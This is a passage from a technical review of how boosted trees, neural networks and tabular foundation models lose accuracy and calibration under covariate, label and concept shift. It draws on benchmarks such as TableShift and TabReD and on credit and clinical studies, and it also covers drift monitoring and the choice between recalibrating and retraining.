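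Liu and colleagues divide a loss of accuracy between covariate and concept shift by comparing the two places on the same mix of cases. They train a classifier to tell which place a row comes from and use its output to weight the rows so that the mixes match. For example, a model might be wrong on 10 percent of cases in the old place and 18 percent in the new one, but on 12 percent and 17 percent once the rows are weighted. Concept shift then accounts for five of the eight points lost, and covariate shift, the change in the mix, for the other three.

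They applied this to shifts between US states and between cities, using census and traffic data. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places, and concept shift was the main cause in at least 80 percent of them. Only one natural shift in their main set came mostly from covariate shift, and it was a change over time, in public health insurance in New York between 2010 and 2017. Most of the evidence that concept shift dominates therefore comes from shifts between places.

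### TableShift: 15 tasks

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. In each task, the test cases come from a group that is absent from training, such as people from a different region or with a different type of insurance. They tried 100 settings per method and chose the most accurate on validation rows from the training distribution, so no model was tuned on the new group. The table gives the gap between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the new group for XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on the validation rows.

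| What the model predicts | What differs in the new group | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | school | −34.49 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | outside estimate of risk | −22.58 |
| Public health insurance coverage | disability | −14.46 |
| Low degree-completion rate at a college | type of institution | −11.16 |
| Death in hospital of an intensive-care patient | type of insurance | −6.30 |
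| Sepsis within six hours | length of stay | −6.05 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient within 30 days | source of admission | −5.94 |
| High blood lead in a child | poverty | −5.12 |
| Diabetes | race | −4.48 |
| High blood pressure | body mass index | −4.36 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | type of insurance | −3.39 |
| Voting in a presidential election | region | −2.58 |
| Receiving food stamps | region | −2.39 |
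| Unemployment | education | −1.28 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | region | −1.25 |

The average loss is 8.4 points, but four tasks account for most of it, and the median is 5.1. Neither number estimates the loss in a typical deployment, because Gardner and colleagues included only datasets where tuned models showed a statistically significant gap. A lender whose new customers resemble its old ones might lose nothing. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in each of five datasets often used for such comparisons. It did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group.

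Across all tasks and methods, accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it, which means it explained about two thirds of the variance in accuracy after the shift. Adding the change in label frequency (how common the positive outcome is) raised this to 99 percent. The four tasks with the largest changes in label frequency also had the largest gaps between accuracy before and after the shift.

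A change in label frequency can lower a model's accuracy even if its accuracy within each class stays the same. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 percent of negative cases and 60 percent of positive ones. If 10 percent of cases are positive, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 percent. If 40 percent are positive, it is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent.

The 99 percent figure is less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because it comes from only 15 shifts. A user also can't tell how far the label frequency has moved until they collect outcomes in the new setting. Nor does the figure show that label shift caused the loss of accuracy, since covariate and concept shift can change the label frequency too.

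Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the size of the gap and either of those two shifts. They suggest that covariate shift may explain the part of the gap that label frequency does not, because changes in the models' predictions were closely correlated with changes in the inputs (0.99). This is weak evidence, since a trained model's predictions can change only when its inputs do, whether or not the outcomes have also changed.

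Several of the 19 methods train a neural network to withstand shifts. Distributionally robust optimization, for example, minimizes the loss on the worst mix of cases within a set distance of the training data. Domain generalization methods look for patterns that hold across several training groups, such as regions, so they could run on only 10 of the 15 tasks.

Some of these methods narrowed the gap, but none closed it. Those that did narrow it lost accuracy on the original distribution and gained none on the new one. Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy on both. The robust methods mostly used plain neural networks, so the results are weak evidence of how robust training would affect boosted trees.

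### When accuracy before a shift is a poor guide

The correlation of 0.81 suggests choosing the model with the best accuracy on familiar data. Liu and colleagues tested this strategy within a single shift. They ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, fitted a straight line to predict accuracy in the new place from accuracy in the old one, and measured how much of the variation in new accuracy the line explained (R²).

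| Shift | XGBoost's loss (points) | Share of the loss from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
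| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Severity of traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

Accuracy in the old place was a good guide to accuracy in the new one for the two shifts that came mostly from a change in the mix of cases. It was a much poorer guide for the other five, and almost useless for traffic accidents. The ranking of the algorithms also changed a lot from one shift to another.

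This is compatible with the TableShift correlation, which pools different tasks. Suppose every model's accuracy falls from about 95 to 90 percent on an easy task and from about 70 to 60 percent on a hard one. The pooled correlation is then high even if, within each task, the best model before the shift is the worst one after it. A user choosing a model has only one task, so the results within a single shift matter more. They support choosing by accuracy on the original data when the mix of cases has changed. When the meaning of the features may have changed, the user needs some labeled data from the new setting.

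Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that pretrained networks with a higher AUC before a shift also tended to have a higher AUC after it. They tested only three TableShift tasks, where the shift gap in AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060. These gaps can't be compared directly with the trees' losses in accuracy, which look much larger, because pure label shift doesn't affect AUC. AUC compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each.

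The home-equity task shows why the two measures can't be compared. Trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy on it, and label frequency differs greatly between its two groups. The test set for the original distribution also had only 278 rows, so its AUC could be off by about 0.03 by chance, and the smallest gaps could be noise. The study didn't run boosted trees alongside the networks, so it doesn't show which family loses less.

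### Do trees lose less than other models?

In the seven shifts in the table above, tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests) lost about as much accuracy as the other kinds of model. Liu and colleagues conclude that trees are no more robust than the other models, and that their good results in the new places may simply reflect a better fit to the old ones.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on nine datasets from TableShift and a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, using test rows from both the original and the shifted distribution. The models' ranks are averages over four measures, including accuracy and AUC.

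| Model | Average rank, original distribution | Average rank, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP (plain neural network) | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Basic neural network | 6.75 | 6.00 |

The models' accuracy ranking hardly changes when the data shift. Boosted trees led after the shift, by only slightly more than before it. Models can keep the same rank but lose different amounts of accuracy. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate and concept shift, with a smaller lead under covariate shift.

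Changes over time may reduce trees' accuracy more than that of neural networks. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industrial datasets, on subjects such as insurance sales, delivery times and house prices, and tested models on later rows than those they were trained on. To measure the effect of this split, they shuffled the rows and repeated the tests with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on the later rows than on the random ones, most clearly against a plain network with number embeddings, which turn each value into several inputs.

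Rubachev and colleagues suggest that trees are either less robust to change over time or better at exploiting information that leaks through a random split. Suppose a delivery service had one unusually slow week. In a random split, the training rows include some deliveries from that week, and a tree can give those dates their own leaf. This improves its score on test rows from the same week but doesn't help it predict next month's deliveries. Under either explanation, a random split overstates how well trees will do on future data.

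This weakens some of the older evidence for trees. The team reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that the data in 53 might change over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for this. Another 11 had data leaks, including the electricity-price dataset on which a random forest had beaten a neural network.

The choice of validation rows also matters. TabReD takes them from the period between the training and test rows, so the models never train on the most recent data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares this approach with other ways of choosing them on the same benchmark. The paper's own time-based method performed about as well as random selection and gave more stable results.

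Data can also lose whole columns, for example when a sensor fails or a data supplier withdraws. Cheng, Jia and colleagues tested this with TabFSBench, a benchmark of 12 datasets. They removed a random share of the columns from the test rows and filled the gaps with substitute values. The table shows accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks.

| Columns missing | XGBoost | CatBoost | Basic neural network | TabPFN v2 |
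|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 62.4% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

With 60 percent of the columns missing, the basic neural network lost the least accuracy, 10.7 points, but CatBoost was the most accurate model at every level of missing columns. XGBoost lost 26.1 points and fell from close behind TabPFN v2 to well below it. CatBoost and XGBoost are both tree models, so these results don't support a single conclusion about trees.

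With 40 percent of the columns missing, the typical error on numerical targets rose by 64 percent for XGBoost and 71 percent for CatBoost, compared with 11 percent for TabPFN v2 and 8 percent for the basic network. The trees had slightly smaller errors than the other two models when all the columns were present, but much larger errors once columns were missing. Only four of the datasets have numerical targets, so a larger test could change these figures.

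### Are trees still more accurate after the loss?

When the data changed, boosted trees were usually at least as accurate as the neural networks of 2021 to 2023. In TableShift, no method, including five neural networks designed for tables, consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on the new groups. In six of the seven shifts that Liu and colleagues studied, tree ensembles were among the most accurate models in the new place.

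The temporal splits of TabReD gave trees closer competition. The ranks below are averages over its eight datasets.

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Several plain networks with number embeddings, averaged | 2.4 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 |
| One plain network with number embeddings | 3.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 4.8 |
| TabR (looks up similar training rows) | 6.0 |

The ranks of the leading models varied by about 1.5 between datasets, so their order is uncertain. The gap between these models and the more complicated networks is clearer. Methods that look up similar training rows beat boosted trees on earlier benchmarks but not here. Rubachev and colleagues think that old rows may be poor guides to new cases when the data change gradually, and that the many noisy or overlapping columns in industrial tables may make it harder to find the right rows.

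Tabular foundation models could share this weakness, because they also predict by comparing a new case with the training table. *TabDivER* (2026) tested them on six of the TabReD datasets and found that rows that look similar can carry outdated outcomes. Choosing a more varied set of training rows helped TabPFN v2, which can use only a limited number of them, but sometimes worsened the performance of models that already select rows well.

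The 2025 comparison by Cheng, Jia and colleagues favors trees over TabPFN v2, but its datasets had only numerical features and up to 50,000 rows, far more than TabPFN v2 was designed for. They recommend TabPFN v2 for small tables, for balanced classes and when only the mix of inputs has changed. Their broader claim that trees are best when conditions change is also based on a near tie in the overall ranking, where CatBoost scored 3.37, XGBoost 3.49 and TabPFN v2 3.53.

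Newer foundation models have narrowed or removed the difference. Tuned networks and trees had led on grouped data in BeyondArena, but *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model matches the best of them on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned neural networks still lead when larger tables are included. The model's maker produced this comparison.

Trees' earlier advantage on shifted data therefore seems to reflect their general advantage on tabular data at the time. For small and medium-sized tables, there is now little reason to choose them for robustness alone. Nobody has yet compared TabPFN-3.5 with equally well-tuned trees on the TableShift tasks.

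### Adapting with a few new labels

When the relation between the features and the outcome has changed, a small number of labeled cases from the new setting can help more than a different algorithm. Liu and colleagues added 250 labeled cases from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California and retrained five kinds of model, including XGBoost and LightGBM. Accuracy improved most when all 250 came from the group in which the relation between features and income had changed most.

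To find that group, the researchers train one XGBoost model on data from each place, weighting the rows so that both datasets have the same mix. They then train a shallow decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. Its leaves define the groups with readable rules.

Concentrating the new labels matters because there are so few of them. Suppose the group includes 1,000 of the Californians and 5 percent of Puerto Ricans. If all 250 new rows come from the group, they make up a fifth of its training data, whereas 250 random Puerto Ricans would include only about 12 people from the group. The method needs some labeled cases from the new place to find the group, so it can't help before any outcomes there are known.

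New labels also help in choosing between models. Tree ensembles and robust-training methods both did substantially better in Puerto Rico when Liu and colleagues selected settings by accuracy on validation rows from Puerto Rico rather than California.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt a model to a new state using only 32 labeled rows from it. They wrote each row as text, in sentences such as "The age is 41", and used a language model to turn the text into 4,096 numbers. A small neural network learned to predict from these numbers in the old state, then trained further on the 32 rows. The idea is that the language model already contains some information about the unrecorded differences between places.

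The study compared 22 algorithms, including boosted trees, at predicting three outcomes when trained in one US state and tested in another. It covered 7,650 such moves between states. For each outcome, it counted only the moves on which the best algorithm beat the runner-up by more than one point. The table shows how often the new method was the best.

| Outcome | Without further training | After training on 32 new rows |
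|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

For public insurance, the 32 newly labeled rows raised performance by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 moves and 5.4 points across the 500 worst. The new labels therefore helped most where concept shift was strongest.

The results are less clear about boosted trees. The trees used only the original columns, because they train slowly on thousands of inputs, so the method had both the language model's knowledge and the new labels as advantages. On income, the method was already the best on 85 percent of the counted moves before the extra training. A fairer test of adaptation would give the trees the same 32 rows, for instance by fitting a few more trees to them.

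Foundation models can also be adapted. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) retrains a small part of TabPFN to improve its accuracy on the group where it does worst. When the model moved between three US states, this raised average accuracy from 78.2 to 78.5 percent and worst-group accuracy from 64.2 to 68.3 percent. That is a better trade-off than the robust methods achieved in TableShift. But in the move from Massachusetts to Michigan, worst-group accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

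Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using 64 labeled rows from the new state. For two of the three outcomes, change of address and public insurance, training further on 32 rows and selecting settings with the other 32 clearly beat using all 64 to select settings.

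## Do the probabilities stay calibrated when the data change?

The probabilities often become miscalibrated when the data change, even if they were well calibrated on held-out rows. Held-out rows come from the same source as the training rows, so checking them shows only that the probabilities match the frequencies in that source. Few studies have checked the calibration of boosted trees on later or outside data, and most of those are small. In several of them, the models still ranked cases well but their probabilities were wrong.

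### Which shifts break calibration

A model whose probabilities are right for every combination of features stays calibrated under covariate shift. A model can also be calibrated when its probabilities are right only on average, but then a shift can make it miscalibrated. In the earlier example, two equally large groups of borrowers all get a prediction of 0.2, although 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other default. If the riskier group grows to 80 percent of these borrowers and the default rate within each group stays the same, 26 percent of the borrowers with that prediction will default.

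Even the well-calibrated credit models of Sudjianto and Burakov had sizable errors for individual applicants. Such errors cancel out in one mix of applicants but may not in another, so a model may lose its calibration when the mix changes.

After concept shift, even a model that was right for every combination of features becomes wrong. Label shift has the same effect, but the user can calculate the correction for it.

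### When the base rate changes

Suppose positives rise from 10 to 20 percent of cases, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times as common its feature values are among positives as among negatives. Only the base-rate odds change, from 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so every case's odds of being positive rise by a factor of 2.25.

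A prediction of 0.30 has odds of 0.429. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 gives 0.964, or a probability of 0.49. The correction has the same form as the one for class weights, and on the log-odds scale it adds ln 2.25 = 0.81 to every prediction. It doesn't change the ranking of cases, so the AUC can't be used to detect that the uncorrected probabilities are all too low.

The correction does harm if the base rate changed for another reason. In the lender example from the previous section, the default rate rose from 8 to 12 percent under covariate shift, but the predictions of 20 percent for borrowers with missed payments and 4 percent for those without were still right. The correction would multiply the odds by 1.57, the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, and raise the predictions to 28 and 6 percent. The average prediction would then be 17 percent, although only 12 percent of borrowers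 default.

With labeled cases from the new setting, the calibration intercept and slope help to separate the three kinds of shift. This is what they would be for the lender:

| Shift | Average prediction | Actual default rate | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 12% | 12% | 0 | 1 |
| Label | 8.5% | 16% | 0.78 | 1 |
| Concept | 8% | 14% | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Under label shift, the slope stays at 1 and the intercept is the logarithm of the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, here ln 2.19. In the concept-shift example, defaults tripled among borrowers with clean records and stayed the same among the others, so no single factor fits both groups. Raising all the predictions until they averaged 14 percent would give 8 percent for borrowers with clean records and 33 percent for the others, when the actual rates are 12 and 20 percent. The average squared error of the probabilities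 would rise from 0.0048 to 0.0057.

A slope of 1 doesn't prove label shift, because a recession that multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would also produce one. The same kind of correction would still work in that case. A more direct test is to compare the features within each class between the training data and the new data. In the training data, 62.5 percent of defaulters had missed payments. That share stays the same under label shift, but rises to 83 percent in the covariate-shift example and falls to 36 percent in the concept-shift example.

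### Credit models on later loans

The credit studies that test boosted trees over time all use loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested it on 293,057 from 2016. The default rate among these loans rose from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. The AUC was 0.652 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.659 on 2016 loans, so the model ranked the later loans no worse.

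The Brier score rose from 0.127 to 0.175, mostly because the default rate moved closer to 50 percent, which makes outcomes harder to predict. A constant prediction equal to each year's default rate would have scored 0.132 and then 0.179. ECE is more informative here. For the boosted trees, a logistic regression and random forests, it was between 0.071 and 0.081 on the 2016 loans, close to the rise of 7.7 percentage points in the default rate. Adding one constant to all the log-odds, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, cut ECE by 64 to 93 percent. This correction helps diagnose the problem, but a lender could not have made it in time because it relies on the 2016 outcomes.

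These results fit a change in the base rate better than a change in what the features mean (concept shift). Models trained on 2016 loans also had an AUC only 0.008 to 0.016 higher on the same test loans. But when Shoeibi and colleagues deliberately altered some labels, their checks responded clearly only to the strongest alteration, which changed 9.2 percent of the labels, and only for random forests. The checks could therefore have missed a moderate concept shift.

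Part of the rise in defaults may also come from how the dataset was put together. It contains only loans whose outcome was already settled, so it includes loans from 2016 that soon defaulted but leaves out those that borrowers were still repaying. Shoeibi and colleagues could not work out how much of the rise this explains.

*CredWise* reports a change in the opposite direction, with the default rate falling from 23.1 percent for loans from 2017 to 15.75 percent for loans from 2018. The AUC of its XGBoost model barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.711. The uncorrected probabilities, inflated by class weights, had an ECE of 0.286 in 2018. A correction that used no 2018 outcomes reduced this to 0.0585, which is still large, probably because the correction was learned when more borrowers were defaulting and so left the 2018 probabilities too high. The corrected Brier score was 0.127, only slightly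 better than the 0.133 from always predicting the 2018 default rate.

### Clinical models on new patients

Four clinical papers from 2026 report calibration slopes and intercepts for patients who were not in the training data. Three used XGBoost: *Development and internal temporal validation of an explainable XGBoost model* (on pregnancy after frozen embryo transfer), *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients*, and *Coagulation dysfunction as an independent predictor of early pregnancy loss*. The fourth, *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, used automated software to choose the model, which may not have been boosted trees.

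| Outcome | New patients | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy after embryo transfer | later patients | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Long hospital stay | an outside group | 0.89 | −0.48 |
| Early pregnancy loss | 70 later patients | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Thirst after surgery | 152 later patients | 0.58 | −1.23 |

The embryo-transfer model stayed well calibrated, and logistic regression did about as well (slope 0.93). The hospital-stay model had a nearly perfect slope and intercept (1.01 and −0.04) on held-out patients from its own cohort. In the outside group, however, its predicted risk of 50 percent corresponded to an actual risk of only about 38 percent. Its Brier score was still better there (0.147 against 0.161), so the Brier score alone would not have revealed the problem.

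The thirst model is the clearest case of good ranking with bad probabilities. It was developed on 928 patients and still had an AUC of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but for them a prediction of 0.5 corresponded to a risk of about 23 percent. Neither the six features nor the outcome rate had changed significantly. The outcome rate fell from 55 to 51 percent, which under label shift would move the calibration intercept by about −0.17, far less than the observed −1.23. Overfitting or concept shift is a more plausible cause than label shift.

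The pregnancy-loss result is weak evidence because, with 70 patients and an AUC of 0.705, the slope has a standard error of roughly 0.2. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Model to Predict Brain Injury* tested LightGBM on only 35 later infants. The predicted risks were too low, and the AUC was about 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1. *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis* reports a better result for an XGBoost model for elderly patients in intensive care. Its slope was 0.93 on held-out patients in Suzhou, and its predictions also agreed well with the outcomes at a hospital in Xi'an.

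There is little evidence on whether trees lose calibration more than simpler models do. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope of 0.9 is a mild fault, meaning that a prediction of 0.90 should have been about 0.88.

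Intensive-care data from Silesia, Poland, suggest why a model's ranking can survive many changes at once. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras of the 2010–2020 registry. A prediction model still kept its ability to rank later patients by risk, and its calibration slope stayed near 1. Only the intercept moved, partly because the changes offset one another. The paper calls this level drift, as distinct from structural drift, in which feature weights change so much that the model needs refitting. The finding is not specific to boosted trees.

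Most of these tests also involve fairly mild shifts. Çınar and Adalı (2026), in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, had far more data than the others. They trained gradient boosting on 87,281 lung-cancer patients diagnosed in 2018–2021 and reached an AUC of 0.840 on 22,012 diagnosed in 2022. They point out that using a later year of the same registry tests stability over time, not transfer to other health systems. The death rate also barely changed, from 35.3 to 34.2 percent. The TableShift results, which cover the largest set of shifts in the previous section, concern accuracy rather than calibration. The field still lacks a study that tests the same tuned trees, networks and linear models under many shifts and reports the calibration slope and intercept for each.

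### A network pretrained on drifting tables

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, compared calibration over time on several datasets. TabPFN learns from artificial tables, each generated by a random diagram of causes and effects. Helli and colleagues added a second random diagram, which takes the time period as input and changes the strength of some links in the first. The network also receives the period of every row, so in pretraining it learns to infer how a table is changing and to continue the change into later periods.

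They tested it on eight artificial and ten real datasets, all small, training on earlier periods and predicting later ones. These are the averages for the real datasets:

| Model | AUC on later data | ECE on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.822 | 0.062 |
| LightGBM | 0.778 | 0.133 |
| XGBoost | 0.793 | 0.147 |
| CatBoost | 0.796 | 0.161 |

The trees' calibration was much worse than the network's, but the comparison favors the network because Helli and colleagues chose the trees' settings by AUC and did not recalibrate the trees afterwards. ECE is also noisy on small test sets. The network's ECE was higher on held-out rows from the training periods (0.103) than on the later data, which is hard to explain except by noise.

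Most of the advantage on real data came from TabPFN itself, not from the drifting tables. The ordinary TabPFN's best result was an AUC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.083. The drifting tables helped far more on the artificial datasets, where they raised the AUC from 0.749 to 0.844.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favorable results for Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift. Every shift that had harmed accuracy still harmed it, and on some datasets the model did worse than ordinary TabPFN. However, several of the datasets are image collections without a time order, which the model was not pretrained to handle, and the test measured only accuracy, not calibration.

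### Watching for trouble before the outcomes arrive

A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, so many monitoring systems watch the inputs. One common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides a feature into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share). For the share of borrowers with missed payments, the lender's three shifts would give these values:

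| Shift | Borrowers with missed payments | PSI | Are the probabilities still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 25% → 50% | 0.27 | yes |
| Label | 25% → 28% | 0.005 | no, defaults have doubled |
| Concept | 25% → 25% | 0 | no |

The only large alarm comes from the shift that does no harm to the probabilities.

Label shift can be estimated from the inputs alone if it is the only change. Lipton and colleagues proposed a method for this, black box shift estimation, in 2018 (cited by Shoeibi and colleagues). In the lender's training data, 62.5 percent of defaulters and 21.7 percent of other borrowers had missed payments. If 28.3 percent of new applicants have missed payments, the estimated default rate is (28.3 − 21.7)/(62.5 − 21.7), or about 16 percent, which is correct. With the covariate shift, the assumption of pure label shift is false, and the same calculation gives 69 percent when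 the true rate is 12 percent.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring the model's SHAP values instead of the raw inputs. They calculate these values for held-out rows from the old data and for the new rows, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's AUC is about 0.5, the model is using its features as before.

Checking SHAP values for changes avoids some false alarms, because a feature that the model ignores has SHAP values of zero however much it changes. It can also find changes that checking one feature at a time misses. In one test, two features kept their separate distributions but became correlated, with a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the SHAP values of a boosted model had clearly changed. In another test, a boosted model was trained on census data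 on commuting times in California in 2014. By this method, California in 2018 was the most similar of the new datasets and Puerto Rico the least.

Methods that monitor only a model's inputs and its response to them cannot detect concept shift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge, because both stay the same when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. The example of concept shift in their earlier paper, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), depends on training another model on new labels and comparing the two models' SHAP values. Stable explanations are therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are still calibrated. In *CredWise*, the ranking of features by SHAP value had a correlation of 0.996 between 2017 and 2018, while the default rate fell by a third.

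Nguyen and colleagues try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels for the new data, using pretrained networks such as TabPFN. They briefly retrain the last part of the network to contradict its predictions on the new rows while staying correct on a few labeled old rows. These aims conflict on familiar data. If the network can easily do both, the new rows probably lie where it was unsure, and the method raises an alarm. It did as well as or better than 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms. Their proof covers only very severe shifts, so the evidence for milder ones is experimental. They did not test the method on trees.

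### Recalibrate or retrain?

Once outcomes are known, checking the level of the probabilities takes few cases. If a model's predictions for 100 new cases add up to 10 positives, chance alone moves the count by about 3 or less, so 20 positives is a strong sign that the predicted risks are too low. Checking the slope takes many more cases. Early outcomes can also mislead. In lending, a default becomes known before a full repayment does, so the first settled loans make the default rate look too high. Comparing predicted and actual defaults within a fixed time, such as 12 months from the start of each loan, avoids this.

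Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of maintaining an XGBoost model on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained it on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. The table shows averages over the nine years.

| Policy | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 |
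| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 |
| Update only after signs of drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 |

Yearly recalibration calibrated the model almost as well as yearly retraining but could not improve its ranking. It also made performance vary more from year to year than with no recalibration. Rahman and Tabassum attribute this to isotonic regression, a flexible method that can fit short-lived noise. Another possible reason is that each correction reflects the previous year's default rate, so it shifts the probabilities in the wrong direction when the rate reverses.

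The last policy used one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years and kept about 60 percent of the gain in AUC. That figure is optimistic, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the policy's alarm thresholds using results from the same nine years. The benefit of retraining may also be specific to this case. The original model was trained only on loans from June 2007 to December 2009, and lending grew quickly afterwards, so some of the gain probably came from having more training data. Rahman and Tabassum also assume that each year's outcomes are known in time for the next year's update, which is unrealistic for loans that run for several years.

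These results support choosing the fix according to what has changed. If the slope is near 1 and the AUC has not fallen, shifting the intercept is enough. If the slope is off but the ranking is intact, Platt scaling on new cases corrects both the slope and the intercept. Shoeibi and colleagues likewise suggest testing recalibration before retraining. If the AUC has fallen, or a model trained on new data ranks new cases clearly better, only retraining can help.

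Hospitals that share a model may each need to correct its probabilities separately. In *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance*, a study of a kidney test for adults with diabetes, an XGBoost model's calibration drifted at individual centers when the researchers applied it to an outside cohort. They fitted a logistic correction to local patients and left the trees unchanged.

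Estimating an intercept takes little data. If 20 percent of new cases are positive, 200 labeled cases give a standard error of roughly 0.2, and an error of that size moves a prediction near 0.5 by about 5 percentage points. By comparison, the uncorrected prediction in the base-rate example was 19 points too low.
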